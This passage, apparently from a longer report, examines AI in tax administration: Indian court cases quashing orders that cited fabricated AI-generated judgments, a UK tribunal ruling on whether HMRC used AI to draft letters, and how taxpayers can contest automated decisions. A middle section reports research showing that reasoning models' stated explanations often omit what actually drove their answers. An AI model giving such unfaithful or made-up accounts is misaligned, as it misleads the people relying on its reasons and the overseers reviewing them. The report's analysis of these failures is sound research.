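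The Bombay High Court set the assessment aside on 6 October 2025, in an order reproduced in Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025). The department had apologised for overlooking the supplier's reply and said the citations were an error it had since corrected. But it maintained that the addition for the loans was right and that the company should use the ordinary appeal it had already filed. The judges disagreed, because the company had never seen how the officer calculated that addition or had a chance to respond to it.

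The judges inferred the use of AI. They told the officer to show where the judgments had come from, then remarked that in an era of AI people tend to rely heavily on what the system produces, and that officials deciding cases must verify such results. The order records no admission that anyone used AI and no finding about which tool was used, but a news agency report carried by ThePrint described the judgments as AI-generated. That is the most likely explanation, though most of what went wrong in the case could have happened without AI.

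The court also cancelled the tax demand and a related penalty notice, and sent the case back without deciding whether the additions were correct. The officer had to issue a new notice listing each proposed addition, allow time for a reply, hold a personal hearing and answer all the company's arguments in the new order. The officer also had to give the company at least seven days' notice before relying on any judgment. This is a simple and effective safeguard, because anyone who looks up a fabricated case will find that it doesn't exist.

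### From a suspicion to a confession

In later cases, the evidence of AI use was sometimes much stronger. The Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a notice about goods and services tax (GST), India's version of VAT, because an annexure still contained an AI tool's suggestions for improving the draft, according to Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions*.

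Thyagarajan, in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, reports that a probationary tax officer in Gujarat admitted drafting an order with AI and citing judgments that were irrelevant or did not exist. The officer blamed inexperience and apologised. According to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026), the order had cancelled a firm's GST registration, and the High Court quashed both the order and the appeal proceedings that followed. On 18 August 2026 the state tax department issued instructions that AI may only assist the officials who decide cases. Two days later the court made any breach of these instructions a contempt of court.

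The largest sum was at stake in a customs case from Surat, where an official had imposed a penalty of about ₹4.25 billion on a man accused of declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones to pay less duty. The Gujarat High Court dismissed his appeal in January 2026. At the Supreme Court he argued that AI had generated several of the legal authorities the official had cited, and the judges checked each one. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and others were real but did not support the official's point. On 2 September Justice Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, set aside the penalty and the High Court's ruling, and the government's lawyer did not object. A different official of the same rank must now decide the case again.

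The Supreme Court relied on a rule it had laid down earlier that year, that a decision resting on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome. Applying the rule even when the penalty could be correct spares courts from guessing how the official would have reasoned without the fake cases, and gives officials more reason to check their citations. It also does limited harm, because the importer gets a fresh decision and may still have to pay.

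In *J M Jain versus Union of India*, the Delhi High Court cited KMG Wires and told tax departments to verify every judgment before they issue a notice or finalise an assessment. But in November 2026 the customs department agreed to scrap another order after concerns that it cited non-existent judgments, Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*.

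Official instructions also address the quality of reasons in general. The Week's *Ask justified specific questions from taxpayers during scrutiny* (2025) reports that a letter from June 2025, before the KMG Wires ruling, made the heads of faceless assessment units directly responsible for notices and orders. Business Standard's *GST officers told to split multi-yr tax notices, substantiate fraud claims* (2026) describes a GST circular of 26 October 2026 that went further. Officers must set out the facts, evidence and law in each notice, and they can't allege fraud merely because records don't match. Their orders must explain why they accepted or rejected each of the taxpayer's points, not just state that they considered the reply. According to Dey's *CBIC issues GST clarifications to curb disputes, tighten adjudication* (2026), the government had complained that some orders were vague or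 ignored the taxpayer's evidence.

These are good rules, but a language model makes it easy to appear to follow them. Until recently, one stock sentence in reply to ten arguments suggested that nobody had read them. A model can now write a paragraph rejecting each of the ten, using the company's own figures, before an officer opens the file. The circular can require an answer to every point, but a judge can no longer treat those answers as evidence that someone considered the points. More taxpayers will soon depend on written reasons from officers they never meet, since India plans faceless GST assessments for nearly seven million taxpayers from April 2027, according to Business Today's *GST faceless assessment from April 2027* (2026).

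### What HMRC would not say about its letters

In Britain the dispute was over whether officials had used AI at all. Companies that spend money on research and development can claim tax relief, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, checks some of the claims. Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business that advises on this relief, was shown letters from HMRC by his clients and their advisers. The letters had American spellings and many em dashes. Some of the letters sounded convincing but did not fit the facts of the claim. Elsbury wondered whether officers were giving a chatbot instructions such as "reject with reasons".

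Small companies could not easily find out. Elsbury said HMRC handled their claims in writing through a central email address, and its letters did not name an officer. He also knew of businesses that had repaid £5,000 to £10,000 of relief, with interest, to avoid the cost and stress of responding.

In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request about the research relief team's use of language models. He asked what it used them for, how it protected confidential research and what human oversight there was. The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) recounts how HMRC's answer changed:

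- In January 2024 HMRC confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it, because disclosure could prejudice tax collection. It repeated this in May.
- In September 2024, after Elsbury had complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, HMRC said that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding anything.
- In November 2024 the Commissioner accepted this, reasoning that uncertainty about what HMRC held would help to deter fraudsters.

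The tribunal overturned the Commissioner's decision on 2 August 2025. It found that HMRC had offered arguments but no evidence that simply confirming whether it held the information would lead to more fraud. HMRC had already confirmed twice that it did, and the judges called its change of position untenable, "like trying to force the genie back in its bottle".

They also thought the public interest favoured an answer. Claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000, and they found it plausible that distrust had put off honest companies as much as scrutiny had deterred fraudsters. HMRC's refusal reinforced the belief that its officers were using AI, perhaps without permission.

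The tribunal found on the balance of probabilities that the letters "indicate" the use of AI. That finding is fairly weak, because the Commissioner did not attend the hearing and nobody challenged Elsbury's evidence. Em dashes are poor evidence of AI use because many people use them. Misstating the facts of a claim is better evidence, although officials wrote letters with such errors long before chatbots existed.

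The tribunal ordered HMRC to state whether it held each piece of information, and then to supply it or give legal grounds for refusing. This order was also narrower than some accounts suggest. *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used*, from the accountancy firm Azets, describes a duty to disclose whether HMRC had used AI in its enquiries.

The Commissioner did not appeal, and HMRC had until 18 September to respond, according to Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation*. *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025) summarises the response, which the Financial Times saw. HMRC said that the research relief team did not use generative AI to work on claims, and that it had not approved the technology for writing letters to taxpayers. The newspaper also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used it without permission. Azets notes that HMRC gave no details of how it limits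 such informal use.

HMRC's answer therefore establishes what the policy was, but a company can't learn from it who or what wrote the letter it received. If an officer used a private account, HMRC may not know either.

The distinction between approved and unapproved use is becoming less helpful. Cattell reports that HMRC plans to give caseworkers AI that summarises documents and answers questions about their cases. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that HMRC had rolled out that many licences for Microsoft's assistant by April 2026, and that its AI chief wanted the whole organisation to have such tools. If nearly every officer has one, a line on every letter saying that AI may have helped would be true but almost useless. A company needs to know what the tool did in its case. Correcting the grammar is harmless, but if the tool summarised 60 pages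 of technical evidence, the company should check whether the summary left out the important part. If the tool recommended the refusal, the company has reason to ask what the officer added.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Anyone with access to a law library can expose a fake judgment, but a reason that is true and relevant yet played no part in the result is much harder to detect. An instruction like "reject with reasons" guarantees that the stated reasons played no part, because the refusal comes first and the model writes reasons to fit it.

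The same thing can happen when an officer leaves the decision to the model and asks it to explain the result. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the decision, with no guarantee that it describes the calculations behind that decision. SHAP and LIME have faults, but they estimate the influence of each input by testing the model, which a language model does not do when it describes its own reasoning.

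In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint added, such as a note in the file data that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

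A tax file contains many possible hints that could sway a model's decision. Suppose a supervisor's note that "this adviser's claims are usually bad" tips 100 decisions towards refusal. If the model's explanations mentioned the note in 25% of those cases, the other 75 companies would receive letters about poor technical evidence and never learn about the note.

The researchers planted those hints deliberately, which may make the problem look more common than it is in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked, for example, whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse. Some models tended to answer yes to both questions or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed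 to reason at length, did so on only 0.04%. Better models can be more consistent, but a consistent model could still be influenced by the supervisor's note every time.

Both experiments used old models, and neither involved tax. A tax authority could run the kind of direct test that Bordt and colleagues recommend by submitting the same file with and without the supervisor's note, instead of asking the model whether the note mattered.

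### When the real reason matters

A tax authority's lawyer could reply that the law has never required decision-makers to reveal their actual thinking. On this view, officials decide on instinct and find the arguments afterwards, and judges sometimes do the same. If the facts in the letter are true and the law supports the result, the company has received what it is entitled to, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the letter.

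This argument is convincing when someone else will decide the whole case again, as the US Tax Court does. If a company's project merely copied an existing product, it does not qualify for research relief, and neither a poor explanation from HMRC's software nor a true account of how the model reached its conclusion would change that. The argument also holds when a simple rule gives one right answer, such as whether a claim arrived before the deadline.

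The reply fails where the law gives an official a choice. The Finnish rule in Jussila's case, for example, allowed a surcharge of up to 20%. A model could write a plausible paragraph justifying 5% because the errors were small, or 20% because the records were poor, and either decision would appear lawful. Whether the official exercised the discretion properly depends on what actually determined the figure. If it was the taxpayer's foreign surname, the decision was unlawful, and the paragraph about poor records conceals that.

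As with audit selection, checking one case at a time can miss bias. If the authority refuses one of two equally weak claims and accepts the other, the refusal letter can be completely accurate and still not reveal the unequal treatment.

The argument is weakest when a court reviews only the reasons it is given. A judge who can't hear the evidence again relies on those reasons as a record of how the official decided, and asks whether they are rational and have some support in the file. A language model is well suited to writing text that passes this test. The Indian Supreme Court's strict rule doesn't help here, because it applies to fake authorities, and a model can just as easily justify a decision with real ones.

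People rationalise too, but a court can question an official about a decision, and an official who has to write out the reasons sometimes finds that they don't hold up and changes the result. An official who leaves the drafting to a model loses that chance. A biased model can also affect decisions in every office that uses it, while a prejudiced official affects only their own cases.

Where a court's review is limited, the tax authority should keep the officer's instructions to the model and the drafts it produced, and let the judge see them. If the officer typed "reject with reasons" on Monday and the company's evidence arrived on Wednesday, the final letter might discuss that evidence at length, but the record would show that the officer had decided before seeing it.

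## Why an explained decision can still be impossible to contest

Someone can receive a clear and accurate explanation and still have no realistic way to change the result. A judge who sees an officer's drafts can undo an unfair refusal, but many disputes never reach a judge. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) list several limits on contestability besides opaque software, including rights of appeal that work badly in practice.

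### What a café owner needs besides the explanation

A hypothetical café owner declares €200,000 in sales. Card companies' records show that customers paid €90,000 of this, or 45%, by card, while similar cafés take 75% by card. The tax office writes to her that low card sales raised her risk score. An officer decides that a café so reliant on cash has probably left some cash sales out, adds 25% (€27,500) to her €110,000 in cash sales, and bills her for 20% VAT on the addition, which is €5,500.

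The letter helps the café owner because she now knows which figure to question. To question it, she needs to know which cafés the tax office compared with hers. Of the 40 it used, 30 are in stations and office districts and take 85% of their sales by card, while ten are in residential areas like hers and take 45%. The average across all 40 is 75%, but her café's share is in line with the ten residential ones.

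She also needs the source data. The file from one card company stops in August, when she changed terminals, so it omits €30,000 in card sales. Her true share is €120,000 out of €200,000, or 60%. Either fact would undermine the estimate. The letter included neither, though the tax office could give her both without naming a competitor. Kuźniacki and colleagues note that Chile's national transparency council ordered the tax authority to tell a taxpayer what had affected how its system classified them.

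Evidence is one of seven things that a successful challenge needs.

| Requirement | What an explanation adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the decision | It can reveal that software took part | Notice to people who receive no letter |
| Time to answer | She can start with the right records | A deadline she can meet |
| Access to the evidence | She knows which figure to ask about | The source data and the comparison group |
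| A fair burden of proof | She can see the assumption against her | A duty on the tax office to support it |
| Affordable help | Her accountant needs fewer hours | The accountant's fee |
| A reviewer with power | The reviewer has a claim to test | Authority to drop the estimate |
| A remedy that undoes the harm | Almost nothing | Repayment, compensation and a halt to collection |

Notice involves telling people about a decision and telling them that they can contest it, and authorities can easily treat the two as one. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure in which people learn of the decision, learn separately that they can contest it, receive an explanation, and then have a way to start a review. People who aren't told that they can contest a decision may understand it and still take it as final. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites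 a survey in which 245 users of online platforms chose not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply.

The burden of proof is a problem for the café owner because, as with Robodebt, she has to disprove an assumption. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would put the burden on whoever operates the system. That goes too far for tax, because owners keep their own books and one with something to hide could keep bad ones. A fairer rule would require the tax office to show that its benchmark suits her café before she has to answer it.

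If she pays an accountant €3,000 and cannot recover the fee, an appeal is worth its cost only if her chance of winning exceeds 3,000 ÷ 5,500, or 55%. A good explanation may raise her chance, but a simple procedure that cost €500 would help more, because she would then need only a 9% chance.

The reviewer must also be willing to consider facts outside the model. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends giving people the right to present facts that are relevant to the legal test but that the system left out. For example, the law taxes a café's sales, not the share of them paid by card. If the owner's card terminal was broken for six weeks, the reviewer should consider that even though the model has no input for it.

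Finally, suppose the tax office collects the €5,500 after 30 days and her appeal takes 14 months. If she wins, she receives about €257 in interest, at 4% a year. That does little for her if the café has already closed because she could not pay the rent. Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, describes this danger in Poland, where the authority could freeze an account under the STIR system for 72 hours and then extend the freeze to three months, so a wrong score could ruin a sound business before anyone heard its side.

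### Court cases with and without evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tried to measure the importance of access to evidence in legal disputes over algorithms. The study covers 168 disputes between 2012 and 2025, in fields such as hiring, credit and government benefits. A dispute counted as a success if it ended in a judgment, an injunction or an official finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), compared with one of 11 for people without it.

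Stewart also graded the explanations that organisations had given.

| Explanation | Won, with access to evidence | Won, without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

On these figures, the quality of the explanation made no difference. But the right-hand column contains only 13 cases, which does not match the 11 in the main count. Stewart coded every case alone and recorded partial access whenever claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do this, so "access" partly measures how good the case was. Lawyers also tend to turn down claims they cannot prove. Stewart accepts that the numbers do not show that evidence causes success.

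Evidence helps a claimant only if the law recognises the complaint. Six claims against online platforms failed even though the claimants had full access to evidence, because US law gives platforms immunity. An American who could prove that IRS audits fall more heavily on Black taxpayers would face a similar obstacle, since a racial disparity alone does not violate the Constitution.

Stewart proposes letting people, up to 50 times, change the inputs, rerun the version of the model that made the decision about them, and see the new score. They could choose which changes to test instead of relying on those the authority selected for a counterfactual explanation. The café owner could enter a card share of 60% and see whether the flag disappears. She would still need the source data to learn why the tax office had 45%.

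The limit of 50 tests would not stop people from finding a single cut-off, although Stewart argues that it would stop them from mapping the model's boundaries. Each test can halve the cut-off's possible range, so seven tests would locate a threshold for card share to within one percentage point. Stewart accepts that fraud detection needs more protection and would let only licensed representatives run the tests in that case. That would make cheating harder, but the owner would again need to pay someone.

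### Contesting a decision and contesting the design

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right, modelled on due process, to challenge automated decisions. This right would supplement system-wide measures such as audits, which had dominated American proposals. An audit might find that a model is accurate for 95% of cafés, but that finding doesn't help an owner in the other 5%.

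Rights to contest a decision can be sorted in two ways. The first is by how much detail is set in advance. A contestation rule specifies the details, such as 30 days to object and 60 days for a reply, while a contestation standard establishes that people may contest and leaves the details to others. The second is by whether the right is procedural, providing only a process, or substantive, also providing grounds on which to win.

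The café owner would do better with a rule, because she cannot afford a lawsuit over what "contest" means. She also needs a substantive ground for her challenge. If she had only a procedure, the reviewer could answer on time, confirm that the officer had applied the 75% benchmark correctly, and uphold the bill. A ground such as "the tax office compared unlike businesses" would give the reviewer a reason to cancel the bill.

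In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada, one of the two lawyers who graded the Buenos Aires explanations, argues for systems that are contestable by design. At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to get a person to intervene in a decision. People should also be able to challenge the assumptions and design choices at each stage of development. An association of café owners could then have objected to the station cafés before the tool scored anyone, which would also have protected owners who never appeal.

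This approach has gaps too. Large chains might run the association, and nobody can foresee at the design stage that one card company's file will stop in August. Human intervention is also too low a minimum. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest cannot be reduced to human intervention or a general objection. An officer can intervene by rereading the café's file and agreeing with the score, without answering the owner's argument.

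The two approaches work best together. Landau and colleagues point out that individual challenges can reveal systematic errors. If ten café owners win their challenges because of the same benchmark, and someone keeps track of the results, the tax office has good reason to change the benchmark.

### The case against explanations, and a case for them

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further and argue that explaining AI decisions to the people affected may sometimes do more harm than good. They identify four purposes that reasons serve in law, and ask whether explanations produced by software can serve them:

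- Reasons improve decisions, because officials take more care when they have to justify themselves. A model does not take more care because someone will read an explanation of its output.
- Reasons support due process by helping people respond. Methods such as SHAP produce clues that a layperson usually needs an expert to interpret.
- Reasons respect the autonomy of the people involved. The researchers doubt that software can do this.
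- Reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Explanations do this well, even when the decision is wrong.

The last point is the most worrying. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A café owner might pay €5,500 because the letter sounded authoritative.

The argument is strongest for fully automated decisions. In most tax cases an official still signs the assessment, and having to write down why a benchmark suits this café could make the official check that it does. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence the people around a model, but expect the effect to be small. The strength of their second objection depends on the type of explanation. A chart of SHAP values might baffle the café owner, while one sentence about card sales gave her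 a starting point. The researchers concede that they offer no alternative.

Daly is more hopeful and argues that AI can help tax authorities meet the demands of the rule of law. He imagines an authority opening a fraud audit with a letter that sets out what counts as fraud, which factors the authority considered and why some carried more weight. Authorities now disclose very little about how their risk systems reach a result, so almost any such letter would be an improvement.

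Daly answers the objection that nobody can know a black-box model's true reasons by arguing that nobody can be sure of an official's either. Courts reconstruct human motives afterwards, through cross-examination and records, and he sees explanation methods as the equivalent. This is a fair point about imperfect evidence, but an opponent conducts a cross-examination, whereas the tax authority chooses its own explanation method. The comparison would be closer if the taxpayer or a court could question the model, as Stewart proposes.

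Daly also thinks honest taxpayers benefit when the tax authority applies the law to everyone. He notes that Britain's tax gap, the share of tax due that goes unpaid, fell from 7.5% in 2005–06 to 4.7% in 2018–19, and that some commentators credit the Connect system. Connect began only in 2010 and much else changed in those years, so the figures do not show how much it contributed. In principle, honest taxpayers still benefit from enforcement, because a café that declares all its sales has to compete with cafés that don't.

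Because flags can be false, he argues that an authority should not attach consequences to one until a person has checked it. A later article, *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025), is more cautious. It argues that the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Convention on Human Rights do not adequately control the risks, and it calls for guidelines that also limit the state's coercive power. It stresses that a prediction is not proof and should not count as a decision.

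### How much a human reviewer helps

Nearly all these ideas depend on a person who can overrule the software. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining that person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A lack of capacity can make the other qualities useless. An officer who has to clear 400 flags in a 40-hour week has six minutes for each, too little to notice that a file of card payments stops in August.

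Reviewers can fail by deferring to the software. Michigan's investigators probably did so, given that the state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings they had handled after a computer flagged the case.

Officers can also follow the software selectively. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 honest cafés with immigrant owners and 100 honest cafés with other owners. Officers who accept every flag send auditors to all 200. Officers who give some owners the benefit of the doubt might dismiss 60 flags against the other owners but only 20 against immigrant owners. Wrong audits fall from 200 to 120, so the review looks like a success, but immigrant owners now face twice as many as other owners, 80 compared with 40.

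The model can then learn from such choices. Daly reports a theory that the Dutch childcare benefits model came to give nationality more weight because it learned from officials who had targeted their checks at particular nationalities.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* claims that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is plausible when the reviewer has the same data as the software and overrules it on a hunch. An appeal is different because the café owner brings records the software never had. A tax office could therefore reasonably discourage officers from overruling scores on instinct, but give them full power to overrule scores when someone produces new evidence.

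Authorities can test their reviewers as well as their models. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous checks on whether human control works, and warns that unchecked oversight could make the harm worse. A tax office could add 100 flags it knows are wrong to its officers' queues and count how many they reject for each group of owners. German law already requires related safeguards. According to Daly, the tax authority there must select enough returns at random for full review, let officials choose others themselves, and regularly check whether its risk system meets its objectives. The random reviews show what the software misses, but not whether officers are too quick to agree with it.

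### What a standard for tax would add

Three proposals would turn some of these requirements into law for tax authorities.

Kuźniacki and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no minimum legal standard existed for explaining tax AI, and called for a global one. They did not draft this standard, but they suggested that taxpayers should know who or what is making the decision and have a faster appeal when no human took part. They also cited a scale with four levels of explanation: the main factors a model uses, all its factors, the factors behind a particular result, and the whole model.

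The café owner's letter reached the third level of explanation because it identified the factor that raised her score. Even a fourth-level explanation would not have revealed the missing card payments, because the mistake was in her record, not in the model. A standard that covered only explanations would leave out the evidence she most needed.

In *(Non)Natural Born Killers of XAI in Tax Law*, Kuźniacki and David Hadwick want legislation to describe each tool and the types of data it uses, set standards for statistical performance, and show how the tax authority will control bias. In their view, more explanation in court can make up for less openness in legislation, and vice versa, so lawmakers can choose the balance. This works for taxpayers who go to court, but a taxpayer who pays because an appeal costs too much never receives the explanation meant to make up for a vague law.

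One reply to doubts about judges' technical skills is that judges cannot sequence DNA either and rely on experts. That is a good answer in a large case, but an expert on the café's risk score could easily cost more than the €5,500 in dispute.

Shams (2026), in *Governing AI in Tax Administration*, compares Dutch, British and European human rights law and finds that all three share four minimum conditions: a clear legal basis, transparency that people can understand, meaningful human oversight, and an effective remedy. In Britain, section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 authorises automation without providing these conditions. Shams wants legislatures to act before authorities deploy such systems rather than repair the damage later.

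For someone in the café owner's position, the proposals would add roughly the following.

| Proposal | At selection | At assessment | At a penalty | Main cost to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for explanations | The factors behind her score | Why the officer chose this result over the alternatives | A faster appeal if no person took part | Explanation tools, and staff to turn their output into legal reasons |
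| Legislative transparency | Public rules on the use of card data and on bias | An argument if the tax office used data that the law does not list | An argument against a tool that the law does not describe | Keeping the legislation up to date as tools change |
| Shams's four conditions | Human oversight of how the tool selects | A reviewer who can drop the benchmark | A person who judges fault, and a route to redress | Trained reviewers and more appeals |

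Legislative transparency would help most at selection, where the owner has no tax bill to appeal and general rules can protect everyone on the list. It would take a lot of work for an authority like the Dutch one, which had more than 100 selection tools and had often not recorded why it chose their criteria. Outside audits would add costs, which Kuźniacki and colleagues warn may be too high for poorer countries. They also warn that auditors can become too close to the organisations they check.

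For assessments and penalties, Shams's conditions come closest to what the owner needs, because they cover the reviewer and the remedy as well as the information. Their usefulness to her would depend largely on how a legislature defined them. A right to repayment after 14 months might meet the legal definition of redress, but she needs the tax office to stop collecting while someone examines her evidence.

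Halting collection during a dispute would cost the tax authority money. If 1,000 businesses each disputed a bill of €5,500, the authority would wait for €5.5 million. At 3% a year, a 14-month wait would cost it €192,500, or about €193 per business. It would lose more if some owners used the time to hide their money, so it would need the power to collect at once when it had evidence of hiding. It could also recover much of the cost of waiting by charging interest to businesses that lost their disputes.
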